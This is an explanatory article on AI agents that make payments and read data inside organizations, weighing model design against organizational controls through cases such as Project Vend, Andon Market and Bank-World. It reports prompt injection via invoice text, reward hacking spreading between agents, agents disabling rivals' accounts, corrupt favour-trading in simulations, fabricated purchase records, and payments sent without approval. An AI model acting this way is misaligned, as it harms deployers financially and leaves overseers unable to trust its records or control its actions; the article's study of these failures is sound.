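# AI agents that pay and read data inside organizations: how structure and model design together create risk

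## AI agents, the organizations that deploy them, and what it means for the two to be aligned

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a payment system or a database. Companies now let agents place orders, move money and read internal records. Usually one organization, the developer, trains the model, and another, the deployer, uses it with its own data, money and rules. The deployer therefore decides which systems the agent can reach and whose consent it needs. A bad payment can result from the model, the deployer's arrangements, or a poor fit between them, and much of the debate about agents at work is over how to divide the blame.

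More than a third of companies in a 2025 survey of over 2,000 respondents worldwide were already deploying agents, and another 44% planned to, according to MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI*. At the start of 2026, much of what agents did was programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of a sample of 998,481 tool calls. Finance, sales and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most.

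### From an instruction to an executed action

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around the model turns that text into actions, using a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act in a system. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay the cleaning company's March invoice. The software sends the employee's message to the model, along with a list of the available tools and how to call each one. The model replies with a request in a fixed format, such as a search of the invoice database. The software runs the search under the agent's credential and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until the model writes that the job is finished or the software reaches a limit on steps. One of those requests goes to the bank, whose computers check the credential and the balance but not the reasons for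 the request.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) strictly separate model output, agent decision and agent action. They divide an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Traditional access control covers only the data. The other three need a check at the moment of action, which they call action control. For example, a company that has decided who may open the supplier list still has to decide whether the agent may add a name to it.

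Under delegated access, the agent acts with the permissions of the person using it, so an assistant working for a junior clerk can open only what the clerk can open. Under standing access, the agent has its own lasting credential, regardless of who is using it. Standing access suits work that runs overnight with nobody logged in, but it also means that a clerk who isn't allowed to see the payroll can ask for it from an agent that is. The long-standing remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires.

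Emails and invoices enter the model as text, just as the employee's instruction does, so an agent can mistake text in them for instructions. Placing such text in material an agent reads is called prompt injection. A line of small print on an invoice asking for payment to a different account may be enough to redirect the money.

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only once somebody acts on it, and the reader may catch the error first. When an agent makes a payment, the money has left the account by the time anyone reads about it, and recovering it takes the cooperation of another bank or the recipient. If an agent sends a salary list to a stranger, the disclosure can't be undone once the stranger has read it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000 actions, were irreversible. It also estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent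 safeguard and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. These estimates rely on classifications by Claude, which had little information about what happened afterwards inside the customers' systems.

The usual protection for such actions is an approval gate, where an agent must wait for a named person's consent before acting. People tend to relax their gates as they get used to an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. New users switch that off in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, and Anthropic concludes that they have changed their style of oversight rather than given it up. Good oversight, on this view, means being in a position to step in when it matters. That is persuasive for code, where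 a programmer can throw away a bad edit, but a person has to stop a bank transfer before the agent makes it.

### Following instructions and staying within authority

Whether the model follows its instructions is a separate question from whether the whole arrangement does what the organization has authorized. The arrangement includes the model, its credentials, and the rules and people around it.

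Either the model or the organization's controls can fail while the other works. Suppose a junior buyer with a $5,000 spending limit tells a purchasing agent to order $40,000 of furniture, and the agent places the order. The model followed its instructions, but the company now has a bill that nobody with the authority to approve it agreed to. In another case, the model might misread a $1,200 invoice and request a payment of $12,000, but a manager who has to approve the payment notices the extra zero and rejects it.

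Sociotechnical alignment is the fit between what an agent does and the deploying organization's goals, rules, lines of authority and accountability. A model that follows instructions well contributes to that fit but does not guarantee it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a related measure. It counts losses relative to the mandate (broadly, the task as someone actually delegated it) instead of scoring only task success, on which the furniture order would get full marks.

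In payments, a mandate is more narrowly a digitally signed record of what an agent is authorized to buy or pay. Mandates can form part of an audit trail, a record from which an outsider can reconstruct who authorized each action and who took it. In the furniture example, a good audit trail would show the buyer's name and the $5,000 limit next to the $40,000 order.

### Where the ideas come from

The term "sociotechnical" comes from research on British coal mining. In 1951, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London published a study of the longwall method, in which miners worked one very long face with machinery. *The Designers' Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology* (Lund, Johansson and Lööw, 2024) reports that under the older "hand-got" method, small groups with their own leaders had experience of the entire mining cycle. The longwall method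 used teams of 40 to 50 men over three shifts. Each man had a specific task, nobody saw the whole process, and productivity fell. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that Bamforth, a former miner, returned from his old colliery in South Yorkshire with news of a different arrangement. In the Haighmoor seam, groups were swapping roles and shifts and managing themselves, with more mechanization than in the old days, low absence and high output. The machinery had therefore not dictated how the work was organized. Trist came to believe that performance depended on how well the people and the equipment fit each other, so the two had to be studied together.

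Economists have studied a related problem between shareholders and managers. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's interest. Jensen and Meckling divided the resulting agency costs into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (guarantees of good conduct, or of compensation for bad), and a residual loss, which exists because perfect control always has a cost. They thought the problem was quite general, writing that it exists at every level of management and that agency costs arise even when two people write a paper together.

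*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that, in economic theory, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. A principal who knew everything the agent knew could in theory write a contract that worked despite a conflict, and an agent with exactly the principal's aims can still do the wrong thing for lack of information. For example, an invoice agent with no aims of its own may not know that the finance director froze payments to a supplier yesterday. Such failures matter because most AI agents of early 2026 arguably had no hidden agenda, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which predicts that this will change once agents act for many different people and companies. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes the same problem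 between agents, when a supervising agent assigns subtasks and has to rely on what the other agents report.

### Three credentials and one invoice

In many companies, paying a new supplier takes three people. A purchasing clerk adds the supplier and its bank details to the system, a department manager approves the invoice, and someone in treasury releases the money. Each has a credential for only one step. This practice, called segregation of duties, splits a sensitive process so that no single person or program can complete it alone. A clerk who invents a supplier still needs a manager to approve the invoice, and a manager who wants to pay a friend cannot add the friend as a supplier.

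The control also catches honest mistakes. Suppose each of the three would notice a forged invoice nine times out of ten, and suppose their lapses are independent. The forgery gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. (Real colleagues are less independent than that, since a manager tends to trust a supplier who is already in the system.)

Now the company gives one agent all three credentials, because waiting for three people took a week. A forged invoice arrives by email. The agent adds the supplier and fills in every field properly. It approves the invoice, which is under the limit and has all the required details. It then pays the exact amount, on the due date, to the account on the invoice. Each step follows its own rules, but the three checks are no longer independent, because the same model reads the same text each time. Whatever made the invoice look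 genuine at the first step will probably make it look genuine at the other two. If the agent catches nine forgeries in ten, as each person did, and its lapses fully coincide across the three steps, one forgery in ten gets through, a hundred times as many as before. The log still shows a supplier added, an invoice approved and a payment released, just as it did with three people.

A better model helps, but one that catches 99 forgeries in 100 still lets through ten times as many as three fallible people would. It has to catch 999 in 1,000 to match them. Insiders are a harder problem. A good model might refuse a dishonest instruction from the person who configures it, but it can't stop someone who copies its credentials, because those work without the model.

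An organization can take away two of the agent's credentials, so that the agent enters the supplier and prepares the paperwork, a manager approves and treasury pays. This restores the control formally, but not necessarily in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A manager who approves 200 invoices in a morning by relying on the agent's own summaries has only formal authority. Giving the three steps to three copies of the same model has a similar defect, because the copies are likely to miss the same forgeries, although a thief with one credential can do less.

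### Knight Capital, 2012

None of this requires a language model. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital had problems with an automated order router and lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission order that settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The router split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when a parent order was full, without retesting the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program, and this code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers.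 Nobody noticed the omission, and no written procedure required a second person to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not review them. When trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. From 212 parent orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Senior staff could see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would stop an order. The technology team was working on the live system with no procedure for incidents, and it tried removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers,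 which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The SEC found that Knight had violated its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with access to the exchanges to keep controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset capital limits. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC judged that a written procedure for a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not review its controls more broadly.

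The comparison with AI agents is limited because Power Peg was fixed code and had no way to detect a problem. A capable model with access to 97 emails about a function that was supposed to be gone might well have raised the alarm, so people who favor better models can fairly cite Knight in support. Still, a second person checking the installation and a working limit on orders would have helped with any software.

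### Better models or better organizations

There are good reasons to expect better models to remove most of the trouble. Misreading amounts, inventing details and obeying text hidden in an invoice are all model errors, and a more capable model should make fewer of them. It can also do some of the organization's checking, by looking up whether a supplier exists or by stopping to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Approval gates delay every transaction, good or bad, and MIT Sloan notes that excessive supervision can cancel the benefit of having an agent.

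Those who put organizational design first can reply that the company decides who has authority to approve an invoice, and a model cannot respect a limit that nobody gave it or built into the payment system. Volume also matters. At 100,000 payments a year, an error rate of one in 10,000 still means ten bad payments, and somebody has to find them and bear the loss. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) takes a moderate position, arguing that technical design and setting jointly determine how agents behave. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) provides some experimental support for the importance of the setting. When its simulations changed the rules under which agents interacted but kept their identities, preferences and payoff instructions the same, the collective outcomes changed. It concludes that deploying agents involves designing institutions as well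 as selecting a model.

Both sides can grant that both factors matter, so the dispute is about their relative importance. The way to settle it is to change one factor while holding the other constant. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues at Tavistock, came close to this by comparing two longwall mining faces in neighboring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men worked as a single group, rotated jobs and shared their pay equally. The divided face reached 78% of its estimated potential output, and the single group reached 95%. Absence was 20% on the divided face and 8.2% on the other. The study compared only one pair of faces, and the researchers claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not its size.

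*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) reports a rough equivalent with AI agents. Six models played government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three structures that differ in how far they concentrate power and how oversight works. A separate model judged the transcripts. The table shows the share of runs with at least one instance of "core corruption", meaning direct abuse of authority or a corrupt exchange of value. The labels name stylized templates, and the results are not evidence about real countries.

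| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "US federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails under every structure. The results for GPT-5-mini and Claude support this. Changing the structure moves Claude's rate by up to 60 points and GPT-5-mini's by up to 45, while swapping one model for the other under the same structure moves it by 38 points on average. The claim is weaker for the Qwen models (a Chinese family, tested here in small versions). Leaving out the 4B version, which is at 100% under every structure, changing the structure moves each Qwen model's rate by only 20 points, while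 the spread between models under any one structure is at least 58 points. The mostly round percentages suggest about ten runs per cell, so a 20-point difference may be only two runs. None of these models is near the frontier of late 2026, so someone who trusts in better models can reasonably say that the study did not test their claim.

The table also shows that the two factors interact. The "communist" template was the worst for GPT-5-mini and the "federal" one was the worst for Claude, so a structure that suits one model may not suit its replacement. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its workplace games. Five of six models traded private favors when the manager's role came with pay. Claude had already done so without pay, and GPT-4o made no deals either way. A company that tested its agents only in the unpaid version would have missed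 most of these trades.

A more direct test would use payments. A company could add forgeries to a month of old invoices and process them all in a copy of its payment system, using an older and a newer model. Each model would do one run with all three credentials and another with only one, with people handling the other two steps. The company would then compare how much money each run would have sent to accounts nobody had authority to pay. A count of invoices processed would favor an agent that paid everything. If the newer model brought the unauthorized total close to zero while holding all three credentials, the better model would explain most of the improvement, at least for forgeries that come from outside. If the total fell only when people held the other two credentials, the improvement would come from dividing the credentials. Real incidents don't allow this comparison. The Binance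 theft and the entry of an OpenAI agent into an Australian Medicare portal each happened once, under one set of permissions, so dividing the blame means reconstructing who held which credential and who was supposed to be checking.

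## Project Vend: an AI shopkeeper and the procedures built around it

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. It lost money in the spring but was making a steady profit by the fall, and Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures and checklists. Anthropic had also upgraded the model, so Project Vend is not a good example of better organization achieving what people expect from better models.

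### Phase one: metal cubes and discount codes

The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic gave it web search, an email tool, a place to keep notes, control of checkout prices and a Slack channel where customers could write to it. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic.

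Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as restocking the shop, when Claudius emailed them for help. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The email tool could not send real mail, so Claudius could not deal with outside companies on its own.

An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others made similar requests. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without research, and the shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. Employees persuaded it to offer discount codes and then to apply them to prices it had already quoted. When one employee questioned a 25% employee discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were employees, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

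Claudius also missed chances to make money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. For a while, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up.

Anthropic blamed the lack of proper business tools and the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. Better tools might not have prevented every problem. On March 31, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out what triggered this behavior.

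### What changed in phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not train either model for shopkeeping and added no new defenses against manipulation.

Claudius also got a customer database, which kept track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. The inventory list now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. This sounds trivial, but a shopkeeper who cannot see the cost of an item cannot tell a discount from a loss. A new tool created payment links, so Claudius could collect the money before ordering. (It also meant that the model no longer had to write out an account name from memory.)

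Claudius could use a web browser to compare suppliers and check prices and delivery times, but Anthropic gave it no way to pay, so that it would always have to check with a person before buying anything. This was an approval gate in the strict sense, because no argument over Slack could get Claudius past it.

In phase one, Claudius tended to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to research both before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but Claudius could now keep to what it quoted.

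Anthropic then added two more agents. One, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. The stress balls sold best, at a margin of over 40%, while branded hats lost 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Clothius even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought.

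The other new agent, Seymour Cash, was the "CEO". It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. In one message, Seymour Cash announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%.

With all this in place, weeks with losses largely disappeared. The shop expanded to New York and London, and Claudius became reliable at finding, pricing and selling goods to customers acting in good faith.

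### Onions, a security guard and an election

Customers acting in bad faith, or just curious, could still lead it into mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, to be settled by paying the difference from the market price in cash. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Seymour canceled the deal.

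When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It dropped the idea after another employee pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the hire would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

During a vote on what to name the CEO agent, one employee told Claudius that an entire part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague, Mihir, had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence. When someone then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO of the business. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

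A better model might have avoided all three. It would probably know about the onion law, and it should doubt a vote count that comes from one interested party. But an ordinary company wouldn't have left these decisions to a shopkeeper. A manager with a purchasing budget usually can't sign a new kind of contract or hire a guard, and shop staff don't choose the chief executive. Claudius had limits on its authority, but only a colleague who happened to be reading Slack enforced the ones on hiring and contracts.

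### Does bureaucracy matter?

Anthropic counted the compulsory procedures among its most effective changes and concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures give a business an institutional memory that helps staff avoid common mistakes. It also credited the research tools, better prompts and the clear division of work between Claudius and Clothius. It did not credit the CEO, Seymour, and thought the shop may have made money in spite of it.

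The experiment cannot establish this ranking because the model and the procedures changed together, and Anthropic kept adjusting the setup throughout. The Decoder reads the weekly results as showing heavy losses in April and May and consistent profits from October on. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model, came out at the end of September, so it may have been introduced at about the time the steady profits began. Customer behavior also changed. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

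Another difficulty with the price research is that Anthropic imposed it through the prompt, and nothing in the software stopped Claudius from quoting a price it had not checked. The procedure worked only to the extent that the model followed it, and a newer model may have been better at following it. The missing payment interface was a different kind of control because it would have worked with any model.

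Even so, Anthropic's explanation is plausible for the easiest changes. The worst losses came from selling below cost, and Anthropic responded by showing the model the cost and making it look up prices. To separate the effect of the model from that of the setup, someone would have to run the old and new models under both setups, with equally pushy customers.

Anthropic lent both setups to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom to test them against adversaries it did not control. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters there manipulated the machine into giving away its entire stock. The procedures had not made the shop safe to leave with people who might try to manipulate it.

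### Agents supervising agents

Seymour Cash, the manager agent added in phase two, most resembled an ordinary control because it approved a subordinate's decisions. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. It turned down more than 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the entire revenue from a sale, so some of the leniency had just shifted from discounts and giveaways to refunds and credits. At night the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

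Anthropic attributes this to Seymour and Claudius running on the same underlying model and so sharing many of the same blind spots. Copies of one model checking the same invoice would have the same problem. A few lines of code in the checkout would have enforced the 50% margin more strictly than Seymour did.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) returned to the question with more agents, working in groups for 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were only told to form teams, some had assigned roles, and some had a CEO agent that the others were told to take assignments from. The games were all bad, and the group's structure made little difference. The choice of model had a large effect on how the agents worked together. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but got few of them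 into the final program. Newer models got most of their changes in.

In another experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents mistook each other for saboteurs and fought back, for example by disabling the others' accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or did not end. The organizational mistake was the same in every run, but Mythos 5, the better model, usually recovered from it.

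These results count against the view that structure comes first, at least when the structure is just a paragraph in a prompt. A CEO agent that can only send messages has little control over agents that are free to ignore it. The same study also found the similarity between agents that undermined Seymour. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others in the same position will make it too.

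### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood, managed by an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, and that it made early mistakes with staff schedules and placed some large, unnecessary orders. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Andon Labs legally employs the attendants and guarantees their pay, so Luna's mistakes do not affect their wages (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026).

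Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consulting a "Board" when it gets stuck. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot visited in September and concluded that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision.

The best-documented decision falls somewhere in between. In August the shop dismissed an attendant who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. After someone reminded it, Luna issued repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the case and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Human review came at the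 step that was hardest to undo.

Luna, the AI, has the formal authority of a manager, but a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he felt almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. When Luna asks him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request so as not to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna sees the floor in photographs, and it has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

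By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has a similar problem, though its manager, Mona, runs on another developer's model, Google's Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). In November the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded its revenue, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026). These losses are weak evidence against AI managers, because plenty of shops run by people also lose money selling things nobody needs. Profit is also a poor measure of whether an agent stayed within its authority.

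Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that the office vending machine now does so well that he doubts people could do much better. He thinks agents do best with a single simple task. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* had just tested another Andon agent, Vendo, asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the conference. The false records are the most worrying failure for anyone who plans to reconstruct an agent's purchases later, because if the agent keeps its own records, an outsider needs something to check them against, such as the bank's list of payments.

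### Two lamps in Cairo

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial in Cairo that had a stricter spending control than either shop, and the control caused its own problems. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, directed two human workers over chat for five shifts. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds (EGP) to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two.

The agent could not pay for anything itself. To buy a part, it posted a numbered spending request, and the workers had instructions to pay only for what a request covered. Each request reserved its amount from the budget until a worker reported a payment or a cancellation. For example, if the agent requested 180 EGP for a phone stand and the worker found the shop closed, the agent could not use that money for anything else until the worker reported the cancellation.

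The workers often left requests open. On the last afternoon, 17 of the 33 requests were still open, and the agent could see only about 100 EGP left to spend. The workers reported paying 3,045 EGP over the trial. So at least about 3,850 EGP, more than half the budget, was held in open requests, though the workers may have spent some of it without reporting it. Between 13:00 and 16:00 that day, 21 of the agent's 78 messages were about bookkeeping.

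The arrangement worked as a limit on overspending, but it failed because it depended on two busy people closing every request, and they had little reason to care. An expiry time on each request would have released the reserved money, although a worker might then have paid for something just after the reservation lapsed.

Ahmed and Khalil attribute the two lamps mainly to the agent's own decisions, not to the bookkeeping. The agent bought only one of a shop's five stands and turned down five sheets of card that could have been made into more lamps. After the first lamp worked, it waited a day before sending out parts for more, then sent them to a technician 75 minutes away. Rides and a courier took about two thirds of the money the workers reported spending.

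Ahmed and Khalil then built Memphis, a simulation of the first two shifts in which another copy of Sol played the workers, the shops and the city. This let them change one thing at a time, which was not possible in Project Vend. Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per run. It delivered 9.2 when given a one-page note, supposedly from a previous manager, that explained where to buy parts, who could wire them and what had gone wrong before. The note helped most with stands, which Sol had been turning down because it compared their price with the price of an electrical part instead of the budget. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2 lamps without the note and 4.6 with it.

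Swapping the model without the note therefore gained about one lamp, while giving Sol the one-page note gained eight. This is better evidence that institutional memory helps than anything from the office shop. The comparison favors the note, though, because Ahmed and Khalil wrote it to address Sol's mistakes, which may be why it helped Opus less. The runs covered only five versions of the simulated city, and nobody has checked whether scores in the simulation predict results with real workers.

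### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad habits from a predecessor's notes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what agents learn from each other's work in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer.

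Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same model and the same rule against cheating.

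Adding a single sentence to the instructions could also greatly increase cheating. Among agents with no teammates' work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated, but 30 of 68 did when the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence was accurate and did not permit breaking the rule, and a manager might well include it to be helpful.

Vaid also tried adding a reviewer, another agent on the same model. Unlike Seymour Cash, which approved too much, this reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated anyway. The cheating still spread because the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it and learn a method that worked. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting it would help. Warnings from an honest agent helped most when they came early. After a warning,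 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels, and Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of that gap may exist because some problems were easier to cheat on, which would raise cheating among an agent and its neighbors alike. But cheating also rose round by round, from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

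The arrangement of agents can greatly change how they behave, but it did not change every model's behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A company using that model would have had no cheating to contain, which is as good an argument for choosing the right model as any in this literature. Other Claude models may not behave the same way, though. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

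All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. A purchasing agent is in a similar position when it reads a shared log and finds an order over the limit marked as paid. Until someone tests this with money, we can only guess whether the agent would copy the order, though Bank-World and the Agent Money Benchmark measure how often agents make payments that nobody approved.

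## Bank-World and the Agent Money Benchmark: do agents respect approvals and budgets?

Two benchmarks from fall 2026 have AI agents handle payments, then check the records for money moved without permission. In Bank-World, an agent works at a simulated bank where a manager has to approve large payments. In the Agent Money Benchmark, an agent uses a small wallet to buy data from sellers who sometimes cheat. The best models rarely fell for the cheats, but some of these models sent large payments before the manager approved them.

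### A bank with an approval queue

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) contains 50 tasks at two simulated banks, such as paying off a loan, releasing money from a reserve or dividing a partnership's assets. The agent can read accounts, loan agreements, policies and emails, and its payments change the balances. It gets one assignment and works alone in half of the tasks, and in the rest it assists Marcus Tan, a manager played by a language model with some scripted rules. Marcus answers questions, revises instructions and grants or denies requests through a queue. Each approval covers one action and one amount, and the agent has to check that Marcus has granted its request before paying.

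Four models each attempted every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. For the tasks with Marcus, half of the score came from automatic checks, mostly of the bank's records, and half from GPT-6.1 Sol, which judged the work against written criteria. An attempt that failed a mandatory requirement scored zero overall. No model fully completed more than 55% of its attempts in either half of the tasks.

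For nine of the tasks with Marcus, Rupawalla checked 316 actions against the approvals in the queue at the time. The actions were loan payments, transfers and draws above $25,000, plus fee waivers. Forty-one had no matching approval, each in a different attempt. The first column of figures covers only attempts with at least one such action, and the last covers all 25 tasks with Marcus.

| Model | Attempts with an unapproved action | No earlier approval | Above the approved amount | Below the approved amount | Attempts fully completed |
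|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17 of 64 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 36.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13 of 63 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 61 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 44.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 of 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.5% |

Despite its clean record, Grok completed no more attempts than Gemini, and it never completed a task with Marcus all eight times. In one attempt, it put the $10,105.91 left over from a truck sale into the customer's operating account and noted that the customer had not said how much to keep there. The customer wanted only $6,000 there and the rest paid toward a credit line. This did not count as an approval failure, and Marcus saw the posting and told the agent to leave it.

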